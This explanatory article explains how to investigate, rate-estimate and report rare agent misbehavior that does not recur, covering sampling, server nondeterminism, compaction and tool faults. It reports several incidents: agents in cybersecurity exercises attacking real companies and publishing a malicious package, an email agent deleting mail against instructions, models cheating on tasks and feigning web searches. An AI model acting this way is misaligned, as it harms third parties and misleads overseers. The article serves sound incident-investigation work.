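# Rare AI agent misbehavior that cannot be reproduced: how to investigate it, estimate its rate and report it

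## What it means for an agent failure not to recur

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps. It writes a command or opens a web page, reads the result, and uses it to decide the next step, sometimes for many hours. Occasionally an agent does something harmful or strange, such as deleting files that nobody asked it to touch or breaking into a computer unrelated to the task. Its developers will then run the task again and watch. If the agent behaves well this time, they have no explanation for why the two runs differed.

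Much of what the public knows about agent misbehavior comes from individual events like this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI systems, lists 44 cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention. Eighteen come from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents (mostly the reports that developers publish alongside new models), and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR notes that many of the public accounts contain so little information that they are hard to grade or interpret. In September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a scheme for tracking, investigating and disclosing single cases, along with six reports.

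### Runs, transcripts and the software around the model

A language model by itself only produces text. It acts through a harness, the software that assembles what the model reads, executes the commands it writes (its "tool calls"), and sets limits such as how long the work may go on. Evaluating an agent therefore means evaluating the harness and the model together, according to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. Investigating an agent also means examining both, because a command that the harness mangled can look from the outside exactly like one that the model got wrong.

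A run is one complete attempt at a task, from the first instruction to the last action (Anthropic's guide uses "trial"). The transcript is the record of a run's instructions, model outputs, tool calls and tool results. Engineers also call it a trace or a trajectory. The context is everything the model can read when it produces its next output. In a long run, the context can be much shorter than the transcript so far, because harnesses condense older steps to make room for new ones. An investigator who reads the whole transcript may therefore see material that the model could no longer read.

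The transcript can also differ from what actually happened. Anthropic's guide gives the example of a booking agent whose transcript ends with the statement that the flight is booked. To find out whether a reservation exists, somebody has to check the airline's database.

Most of the variation between an agent's runs is ordinary unreliability. An agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time, so a few more runs will usually produce another failure. Failures are harder to reproduce when they happen once in thousands of runs or depend on something that has since changed.

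### Four meanings of "reproduce"

Suppose an agent frees disk space on a company's servers every night, and one night it deletes a folder of customer backups. Engineers who report that they "couldn't reproduce" the deletion may mean any of four things, which are evidence for different claims.

The engineers may have done a rerun, which means starting the same task again from the beginning, with the model writing new outputs and the servers returning whatever they return that day. If the agent deletes backups again, the engineers know that the failure can recur, and they have a second example to study. If it doesn't, they learn little, because the servers have changed since the first run (the folder is gone, for example), and the model might have written something different even if they hadn't.

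A replay re-executes the recorded run, feeding back the recorded model outputs and tool results so that the same events occur. The engineers can stop at any step, inspect the model's context, and check whether the harness executed the delete command as written. A replay is useful for establishing what happened, but it can't show how likely the deletion was because the model produces nothing new.

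Engineers can use resampling to estimate how likely a failure was from a given point in a run. They restore the transcript up to that point, such as the step just before the command that deleted a folder, and let the model continue from there many times. A grader, which is a model or program, then labels each continuation as containing the behavior or not. If 30 of 200 continuations delete the folder, the probability of deletion from that point is about 15%. This estimate applies only to runs that have already reached that point, and resampling from there doesn't measure how often runs reach it. The engineers can also change one line of the transcript and resample to find out whether that line mattered.

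The last possibility is a reconstruction, a new test situation that resembles the original one, with a different server and different folders but the same sort of confusion. It can work when the record is too thin to restore the original situation, and it can show whether the failure belongs to a wider family. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes something similar. During a period of internal use, a long-running model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had not captured, and the company built new evaluations from those failures. If the agent does not fail in a reconstruction, that may only mean that the builders left out a condition the original failure depended on.

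Even careful writers use "replay" loosely. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes "replaying" transcripts in experiments where the model generates a new continuation, which is resampling. Readers of such accounts do better to go by what the investigators held fixed than by the verb they used.

### Seven runs that reached the real internet

That assessment, dated September 9, 2026, and Anthropic's earlier report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026), together describe the best-documented case of rare agent misbehavior so far. The four incidents, each involving a different Claude model, happened in "capture-the-flag" exercises supplied by an outside partner, Irregular. In these exercises, a model has to break into a fictional organization's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the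 flag. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them. No prompt specified which systems the models were allowed to target.

Claude Mythos 5 found instructions inside the exercise that told a made-up company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. It needed an email account to do this, and a phone number to get the email account. It tried to get money to pay for a number, failed, and eventually found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, apparently all belonging to security firms that scan new software. One scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that firm's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. In its written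 reasoning, the model kept calling the internet a simulation for most of the run of nearly 1,900 actions.

An internal research model lost its target when the environment shut it down after 24 hours, as configured. The model tested whether the internet it could reach was real and concluded that it was a sealed replica. It then scanned some 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. Later in the run, it recognized the name of a real company, declared that company out of scope and stopped. Anthropic's experiments on the transcript suggest that this ending was lucky.

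The fictional target in one exercise had the same name as a real company, whose website Claude Opus 4.7 could reach. This led the model to attack the real company in four separate runs. In all four, its reasoning acknowledged at some point that the system was real, but it did not stop for that reason. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded user records and deleted a user's account.

In the earliest incident, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke its own exercise by giving its target an IP address that conflicted with another machine's. It tried to abort the task, but the command failed because of a fault in the harness, and it tried seven more times over the rest of the run. Between attempts, it got into a third party's machine, found a password in a file there, gained administrator access, changed settings and read one person's personal information. It stopped when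 it ran out of tokens.

There were seven runs, and three of the four incidents consist of a single run each. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures but has since judged the models' behavior misaligned. That change depends largely on how much one can learn from so few transcripts. Simply rerunning the models was not a realistic option, because closing the network path would change the situation they faced, and if it stayed open they might attack the same companies again.

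### Rare situations and rare responses

A failure can be rare because the situation that triggers it is rare. Suppose, in the case of the deleted backups, that a server was switching to a spare disk for half a minute that night, and the listing the agent received gave the size of the backup folder as zero. The agent's instructions were to remove empty folders, so it removed the folder. It would do so nearly every time it received such a listing, but only one run in 5,000 receives one.

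In the other version, nothing unusual happened on the servers, the listing was correct and the instructions were the usual ones. The failure was a rare response by the model, which in one run out of 5,000 writes a delete command with the wrong folder name.

The company's logs would show the same number of lost folders either way, because the rate is a product:

rate per run = (probability of the situation) × (probability of the failure, given the situation)

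In the disk-switching story, that product is roughly 1/5,000 × 1, and in the wrong-name story it is roughly 1 × 1/5,000. A clean rerun means something different in each. If the situation was rare, reruns on a healthy server leave out the cause, however many the engineers do. They could all come out clean while the agent is still certain to delete the next folder that appears to be empty. Once the engineers put the false listing back, they should see the failure on the first or second try. If the response was rare, every rerun can reproduce the failure, but the chance is only about 1 in 5,000. Even with nothing fixed, a hundred reruns would all come out clean about 98% of the time. More reruns do help in this case, but it takes about 5,000 on average to see one failure.

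The line between the situation and the agent's response depends on how specifically the situation is described. If the situation is "a nightly disk cleanup", the false listing is one of the things that may or may not happen during it. If the situation is the exact context at the moment of the delete command, only the next output is left to chance, and resampling measures how that output varies. An investigator who calls a failure a rare response therefore has to specify the situation that the agent was responding to.

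Real incidents tend to mix the two, and the Anthropic case does. The situation was unusual: the network was open, contrary to the prompt, and the target had vanished or the models could not get its flag. In that situation, the models' conduct may not have been rare. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs, which is hard to explain as a rare output, although how hard depends on how many other runs of that exercise left the company alone. Anthropic says it does not know the first factor in the product, which is how often conditions such as an impossible task or ambiguous authorization arise in deployment. Without that number, even a very good estimate of how the models respond does not give a rate for ordinary use.

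### One in a million, a billion times a day

It is tempting to let a failure go if nobody can make it happen twice. Whether that is reasonable depends on the exposure, the number of runs, messages or actions in which the behavior could have occurred and would have been seen. Take a behavior with a rate of one in a million per message, in a service that handles a billion messages a day:

0.000001 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000 events a day

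A developer who tried 10,000 messages before release would have had about a 1% chance of seeing the failure even once. If it occurs a thousand times a day after release, whether that is tolerable depends on the harm it does. A thousand oddly worded replies are a nuisance, but a thousand deleted backup folders would put the company out of business. The failures may also be spread unevenly among users. A failure caused by a rare response can affect any user, while one caused by a rare situation may repeatedly affect the same few customers, such as those whose servers switch disks every night.

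The unit of a failure rate matters as much as the number. A rate of one in a million per action comes to roughly one in 530 per run for a run as long as that of Mythos 5, if every action carries the same risk. OpenAI similarly says that persistence gives its long-running model more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

### The order of work

METR has urged AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to the news site The Decoder. When a failure will not repeat, the order of the steps matters, mainly because evidence degrades over time.

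1. Secure the record. Logs expire, servers change and developers retire model versions, and every later step depends on knowing what the model had in its context.
2. Find out why the rerun differs. This may already settle whether the situation or the response was rare.
3. Study the recorded moment, by resampling and, where the record is too thin, by reconstruction. Doing this before step 2 risks measuring a situation that was never the one at issue.
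4. Estimate the rate, which takes a definition of the behavior and a count of the exposure.
5. Test the fix against that rate. A clean week after a change means little if nearly every week before it was clean too.
6. State what follows for the safety of the system, with the unit of the rate and the gaps in the record attached.

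## Why the same request can give a different answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, and the serving software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The drawn token joins the context, and the model computes new probabilities for the next one. A rerun draws every token again, and a long run has many thousands of them, so two runs of the same task nearly always differ somewhere.

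### Drawing the next token

Suppose the agent that frees disk space has written a delete command up to the name of the folder, and only three names are possible. The model gives "cache" a probability of 90%, "tmp" 9.8% and "backups" 0.2%. On average, one draw in 500 will delete the backups, even though the server is healthy and the software works as designed.

The odds also depend on the temperature, a setting that concentrates the draw on the likeliest tokens or spreads it out. For a temperature T, the software raises each probability p to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

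new probability = p^(1/T) ÷ (sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens)

| Temperature | "cache" | "tmp" | "backups" | Chance of "backups" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.6% | 24.0% | 3.4% | 1 in 29 |
| 1 | 90% | 9.8% | 0.2% | 1 in 500 |
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 1.2% | 0.0005% | 1 in 205,000 |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | none |

The formula has no value at temperature zero, where the software simply takes the most probable token every time. Engineers call this greedy decoding.

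Many services also use top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens before the draw. The software keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999 according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. Here, "cache" and "tmp" are enough to reach 0.99, so the agent can't name the backups folder at that threshold, though it still can at 0.999. An engineer who reran the command at temperature 1 with the lower threshold would never see the failure, regardless of the number of attempts.

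The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Fixing the seed repeats a run only if the probabilities stay the same too.

### One token, then a different run

Most changes of wording make no difference to the outcome. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) proposed that there are exceptions, called forking tokens. These are single tokens whose replacement by another likely token can change the rest of the text significantly. In an agent, a different word can also lead to a different command, and every later step then builds on a different result.

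Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software problems, with ten runs per problem for each combination of model, harness and temperature. Pairs of runs typically began to differ within the first 1% of their length. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, the median first difference came at token 5 at temperature 1 and at token 56 at temperature 0.

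In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model Qwen3-32B had to add a feature to Django, a framework for building websites. The runs matched for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and failed. The other searched the whole directory, examined more of the code and solved the problem.

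Bjarnason and colleagues trace the opposite outcomes to that difference in phrasing. Two runs can't establish this, because later differences might have mattered more. It would take many continuations from each wording to find out whether "search" leads to more failures than "check". Similarly, an unlikely token shortly before an incident isn't necessarily its cause. If one token in a thousand were an unlikely choice, a run of 50,000 tokens would contain about 50 of them, nearly all harmless.

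Such differences can grow larger in longer and more complicated tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test in which agents operate business software, found that scores varied most from run to run on tasks that involved several applications and least on simple tasks in one application.

### Temperature zero on a shared server

The Django runs differed even though the software always took the most probable token, because the probabilities had changed slightly. These changes begin with rounding.

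Computers store the numbers inside a model with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine that keeps three significant digits has to add 1,230, 4, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,234 back to 1,230 after each 4, so the total is 1,230. If it adds the numbers in pairs first, it gets 1,230 and 8, which add up to 1,238 and round to 1,240.

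The order depends on how the software divides the work. A graphics processor (GPU) carries out each operation, such as a sum or a matrix multiplication, with a small program called a kernel. To use the GPU efficiently, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a kernel that adds four numbers for each request. When the batch holds one request, the kernel splits the four numbers between two processing units, each of which adds a pair. When it holds four requests, there is enough work for each unit to take whole requests and add the numbers from left to right. With the numbers above, the sum would be 1,240 for a request processed alone and 1,230 for the same request in a batch of four.

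The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the service at the time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, identifies this variation in batch size as the main reason nearly all hosted models give varying answers at temperature zero. It rejects the popular explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order and add their results as they arrive. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time, but multiplying a single row of numbers alone, and then as one of 2,048 rows, gave different results for that row. A server would therefore return the same outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but each user controls only their own requests.

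The resulting differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) records such a case. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run with the same text so far, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding picks a different word in each run, so the model then continues from a different text.

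Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The company then switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 new answers were identical.

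At temperature zero, the model does not sample its answers at random. Those eight answers came from the combination of the prompt and the batch in which the server happened to process it. A failure like this is rare because the batches that trigger it are rare, even though the prompt is the same every time. An ordinary transcript does not record the batch.

Most such changes are harmless. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,319 school mathematics problems through a server at three levels of load. For one model, the text changed on 790 problems but the final answer changed on only 33. For another, the counts were 484 and 16. But an agent that takes hundreds of steps has many more chances for a small change to matter than a model answering one question.

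### Other machines and other number formats

Factors other than batch size also alter the order of addition. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, presented at the NeurIPS conference, Yuan and colleagues tested four models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests.

The variation was largest in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the accuracy of one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. The length of its answers to the same problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not reason at length, the figures were 1.71 points and 211 tokens. The competition has only 30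 problems, so 9 points is less than three problems. The lengths are also not directly comparable, because the reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048. Still, the reasoning models, like agents, produced far more text over which a small difference could grow.

Precision had a large effect. Models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that has 7 bits for the digits after the leading one, while the 32-bit format FP32 has 23. On MATH500, another set of mathematics problems, over 90% of the reasoning model's answers diverged somewhere across the 12 set-ups under BF16, compared with 2.2% under FP32. Running everything in FP32 roughly doubles the memory and time a model needs, so few services would do it for all their traffic.

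Higher precision makes a changed token unlikely, but it does not make the arithmetic identical. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested seven operations in standard FP32 on three GPU types, and none gave the same result on all three. They got identical results by writing kernels that add numbers in the same order on every type. An investigator who reruns an incident on a spare machine instead of the production servers may change the GPU type, the number of GPUs and the batch size at once.

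### What identical outputs cost

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't always divide the work in the quickest way. In Thinking Machines Lab's own test, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34.35% in SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving models.

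Making one answer deterministic can also slow down other users' requests. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test in which a server was handling eleven requests, one of which needed a deterministic answer. The whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and output per second fell by 56%. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74% and found a method that loses less speed. It keeps the fast kernels but processes each prompt alone and pads the later batches to a constant size.

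By November 2026, the slowdown from deterministic inference had become much smaller, at least in research. Xin and colleagues found that the deterministic modes built into SGLang and its main open-source alternative, vLLM, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. Their own system, Detent, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. It keeps most of the fast kernels and fixes only the few values through which the batch affects which kernel is chosen.

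Common serving software offers determinism as an option. vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, a documentation page from November 2026, describes a beta feature that the operator has to switch on. The feature works on Nvidia GPUs from the A100 generation onward and on some AMD and Intel chips, whereas an earlier version of the page listed an Nvidia H100 or newer as a requirement. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a mode that is also off by default. This mode supports temperatures above zero by letting each request include a seed, and repeating the request with the same seed gives the same answer.

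None of this reproduces an incident that happened on a server in its standard mode. Deterministic kernels add numbers in a different order from the standard ones, so a rerun on them may diverge from the original at the first near-tie between tokens. Zhao and colleagues also guarantee identical outputs only when the model weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and division of the model across GPUs stay the same.

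### When the fault is in the servers

Rounding differences occur on servers that work properly, but server faults can also change a model's answers. Between August and early September 2025, three server faults made Claude's answers worse for some users. Anthropic's postmortem shows how easily an investigator could mistake a server problem for a tendency of the model.

- On August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for much longer contexts. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. A routine change in how the company spread traffic, on August 29, made it worse, and in the worst hour, two days later, the share was 16%. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had repeated trouble while others had none.
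- On August 25, a faulty setting on one type of server began to give high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, or code with obvious errors. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.
- A change to the token-selection code, also from late August, exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. A fast method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes dropped the most probable one altogether.

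The compiler bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. It also depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5. It could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there anyway.

In the disk-cleaning example, dropping the most probable token would remove "cache" and rescale the remaining probabilities to 98% for "tmp" and 2% for "backups". The chance of deleting the backups would rise from 1 in 500 to 1 in 50 without any change in the model. Engineers who reran the task after the repair would see the old rate again. They might attribute the deletion to a rare response by the model, or credit a prompt change they made that week for the lower rate.

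The company's usual tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three faults overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms. The engineers could compare the timing of complaints with the timing of changes, but they did not at first connect a jump in complaints on August 29 with that day's change in traffic. For a single strange run, the equivalent check is to find out which server handled it, what the provider had recently deployed, and whether unrelated tasks went wrong on the same servers.

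A server fault would explain one garbled command much better than it would explain behavior that a model continues and justifies over many steps. A corrupted token might have triggered Claude Mythos 5's first step toward publishing a malicious package, but it would hardly explain the hundreds of coherent actions that followed.

Providers and intermediaries also change settings deliberately. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers' models, ignored one setting for how much effort recent Claude models should put into reasoning until June 22, 2026, when it began passing the setting on. The same request could therefore produce a different amount of reasoning before and after that date. Default settings can also differ between models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* warns that a request with no effort setting runs at medium effort on Claude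 Opus 5.5 and at high effort on Claude Fable 5.2. The request succeeds on both models, but the cost, speed and results differ.

### What to hold fixed

Before reading anything into a clean rerun, an investigator should know which of these conditions matched the original run.

| Condition | On one's own servers | Through a provider's API |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact weights | The most specific version name on offer |
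| Temperature, top-p and seed | All adjustable | Depends on the provider and model |
| Reasoning effort | Adjustable, if the model has such a setting | Adjustable on some models; best set explicitly |
| Full text that reaches the model | Can go in the log | Partly hidden if the provider adds text |
| GPU type and number, number format, serving software | All adjustable | Outside the user's control |
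| Batch size | Fixed, or harmless in a deterministic mode | Depends on other customers' traffic |

The full text sent to the model is worth checking because it can change even when nobody has edited the prompt. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard template for the Llama 3.2 models inserts a date. When their tests ran past midnight, the new date made outputs diverge on up to 37.6% of prompts that otherwise showed no divergence. The hardware appeared to be the cause.

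A logged setting may also have had no effect. Anthropic tells users of Claude Fable 5.2 to leave out temperature and top-p, and OpenRouter ignores both for Claude Opus 4.7. A log that shows "temperature 0" for a request to Opus 4.7 through OpenRouter is therefore not evidence of greedy decoding. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, suggests reporting how often the model chooses the recorded action again, rather than assuming that it will. Shah also found that a local model with a fixed seed repeated its runs exactly when it handled one request at a time. Exact repetition also requires the tools to return the same results as they did the first time.

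Setting the temperature to zero to make runs repeatable can also change the behavior under investigation. In the 60,000 runs that Bjarnason and colleagues collected, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature zero with the same harness. If the incident happened at temperature 1, a rate measured at temperature zero describes a noticeably different system.

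A deterministic set-up makes a run repeatable, which helps engineers find out what happened in it, but it does not show how often the behavior occurs. Suppose the disk-cleaning agent runs at temperature 1 on a deterministic server, with the seed set to 42, and chooses "cache". A thousand reruns with that seed will all give "cache", so together they count as a single observation. The same would be true of another seed that gave "backups" every time. To estimate the rate of 1 in 500, the engineers have to vary the seed. A thousand different seeds would produce about two runs that delete the backups, and the engineers could then repeat either run exactly.

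## Why the original situation is hard to restore

Even on a deterministic server with the original seed, an agent repeats its run only until a tool returns something different. If the agent that frees disk space reads a folder listing with one more file than on the night of the incident, the model continues from a different context. An agent's harness also gives it material to read, such as notes from earlier sessions or a summary of its own earlier steps, and restarting the task usually produces new versions of this material.

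Each row below gives one way in which the deletion of the backups could disappear on a rerun, although nobody has fixed anything.

| The run depends on | On the night of the incident | On the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The backups folder existed | The agent has already deleted it |
| Databases | Another program had locked the list of active customers, so the agent took their folders for abandoned ones | The lock has gone and the query succeeds |
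| Clocks | The run passed midnight, and that day's files became old enough to delete | The run starts and ends in one afternoon |
| Network services | The service that lists protected folders was down | The service is back |
| Other agents | A second agent was moving the backups and had left the folder nearly empty | The second agent is not running |
| Memory from earlier sessions | An old note described the folder as temporary | The test account has no notes |
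| Transient tool errors | A listing broke off halfway, before the file named "do not delete" | The listing is complete |
| Summaries written by the harness | After hours of work, a summary left out the instruction to spare backups | The rerun is too short to need a summary |

Several of these conditions occurred in the cybersecurity exercises that reached the real internet. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 decided that its surroundings were staged partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. On a test machine set to another year, the model would not have had that reason. The same upload to PyPI might now fail, because PyPI has since received details of the attack. Claude Opus 4.7 found accounts with names like "ctf@example.com" in the real company's system, and Anthropic suspects that other AI instances had left them there. "CTF" stands for capture-the-flag, so the names could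 have made the site look like part of the exercise.

### Errors that clear up by themselves

Tools often fail for short periods, and agents don't always notice. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, deliberately broke the tools of four agents working with real files, databases and a local web server. In 2,100 runs with a planned fault, the agents gave the right answer 45.6% of the time and confidently asserted a wrong one 17.3% of the time. In the rest, they reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result.

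Some of the faults were temporary, so the service may be working again by the time of a rerun. After a timeout, a network error or a locked database, each retry had a 50% chance of success. Even so, 14.7% of the runs with a timeout ended in a made-up answer.

Truncated results led to made-up answers most often, in 38.3% of runs. In one case, an agent received only half of the rows and reported their sum, $32,000, as total revenue. The correct figure was $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues also kept the point of failure the same and varied only what the tool returned. Misleading partial data led to made-up answers in 35.2% of runs, compared with 16.0% for an explicit refusal. A truncated result has no error message, so it looks like a successful call in the transcript. In the experiment, truncation persisted when the agent retried, but on a live system it could be as brief as a timeout.

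### What the harness keeps and drops

Many agents keep notes between sessions, and some harnesses periodically condense those notes. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites tests of 49 combinations of memory system and model. In 48 of them, condensing kept a claim but dropped the limits that its source had put on its use. For example, a user's permission to delete one project's temporary files could become a note that temporary files are fine to delete. When facts had reversed, systems that only added notes performed worse than agents with no memory. A rerun from a new account may therefore go well because the account has no old notes.

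Within a single session, harnesses usually have the model summarize older steps and continue from the summary, which engineers call compaction. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, tried out an email agent in a test inbox for weeks without trouble. In her real inbox, the agent deleted her mail despite an instruction to ask first. In a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Yue explains that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction. Running the agent in the test inbox again would not have reproduced the failure.

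In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on this incident. They asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction, which came at 100,000 tokens. Afterwards, when a scripted message told it to continue, it deleted emails in 30 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the compaction summary omitted the instruction to wait (37%), and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%). Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, which suggests that the rest of the summary mattered too. In one session, the summary had changed the task to deleting promotional and spam emails.

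The amount lost also depends on how often the harness compacts. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. With a limit of 160,000 tokens, two GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average. At 380,000 tokens, the averages were between 0.7 and 2 for those models and Claude Opus 4.6. An engineer who raises the limit to make a rerun easier to read may therefore fail to reproduce the misbehavior, because the agent still has the rule whose loss caused it.

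Summaries are especially likely to drop prohibitions. In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries dropped 36.8% of instructions about what not to do or touch, but only 6.2% of descriptions of what to build. Even when a rule was lost, the violation may have had another cause. In the program-rebuilding runs, the cheating began before the first compaction, so the loss of the rules can't explain how it started. Models also make less use of instructions that are far back in a long context, even if those instructions are still there. *Governance Decay* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from losing instructions in a summary. A short rerun removes both problems.

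Compaction can also change how a model describes its situation. Anthropic stopped the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Between the first and second compactions, it almost never acknowledged that they might. Immediately after the second, it did so about 40% of the time. The model writes a new summary on every rerun, which may change how it interprets its situation.

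A failure may depend on a condition that few people would think to record. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug in its coding agent from March and April 2026. If a user left a session idle for more than an hour, the harness was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning once. Instead, it cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, so the agent became forgetful and made odd tool choices. Engineers who repeated a user's session without the hour's break would not have triggered the bug. Anthropic could not at first reproduce the problem through its own use of the product or its tests. Two unrelated experiments made the problem harder to see, and Anthropic took over a week to find the cause.

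### Real conversations, regenerated responses

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study published in June 2026, measures how much behavior can change even when researchers restore the text of a situation exactly. To forecast how often a new ChatGPT model would misbehave, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, and cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model then wrote the next response, and graders checked it for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After the release, the same graders checked the model's responses to real users. This is resampling on a large scale, except that a different model continues the conversation. The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models.

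The forecast for GPT-5.4, based on conversations with GPT-5.2, could be wrong for two reasons. People might bring different conversations to the new model, or the simulation might differ from the real service in its software and tools. To separate these, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 regenerate responses in its own conversations, which gives a "regenerated rate" for each kind of misbehavior. The total error is then a product:

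observed ÷ forecast = (observed ÷ regenerated) × (regenerated ÷ forecast)

The ratio of the observed rate to the regenerated rate reflects differences in the environment, because the model and the conversations are the same. The ratio of the regenerated rate to the forecast rate reflects differences in how the conversations begin, because everything else is the same. If one ratio is too high and the other too low, the errors partly cancel in the ratio of observed to forecast.

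OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of only a factor of 1.5. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. With a perfectly faithful environment, the largest error in any category would have been about a factor of 2.5. The conversation beginnings can therefore explain a factor of at most 2.5, which leaves a factor of at least eight due to the environment.

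Williams and colleagues suspect that the environment errors arose mainly because they generated the responses through a different sampling pipeline from the one that serves real users. They have since addressed this. The comparison of rates shows that something in the environment was responsible, but not that it was the pipeline.

The regenerated rate is the more worrying number for someone investigating an incident. For calculator hacking, it was at most about 4 per 100,000 turns, even though the right model was continuing the right conversations. A team that regenerated 10,000 responses would have had at least a 65% chance of seeing no cases, compared with about 3% at the real rate.

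The date of the conversations matters too. For a typical category, rates varied more from week to week within one model's period of use than from one model to the next. OpenAI updated the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) during those periods, which may explain some of this variation. Whatever the cause, a rerun several weeks later may run under different conditions, even if the model name is the same.

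### Simulating the tools

Most of this evidence comes from chat, where much of the situation is in the text. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and services outside the text. Rebuilding all of these files and services is often impractical, and rerunning the agent on the live systems could repeat the harm. Williams and colleagues instead had another model, GPT-5.4, simulate each tool's responses. They tested this on about 120,000 runs of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, by OpenAI employees, and included only runs for which they had the full state of the code.

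They gave the simulating model four aids:

- The original run, so that an identical tool call could receive the identical result and a similar call a plausible variation. This also helps bring back temporary failures, which matters because unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behavior, according to the researchers.
- The code as it was at the time, including files that the version-control system did not track. The simulator could execute commands on this copy and return the real output.
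- A searchable collection of tool calls and responses from other conversations.
- Read-only access to network services.

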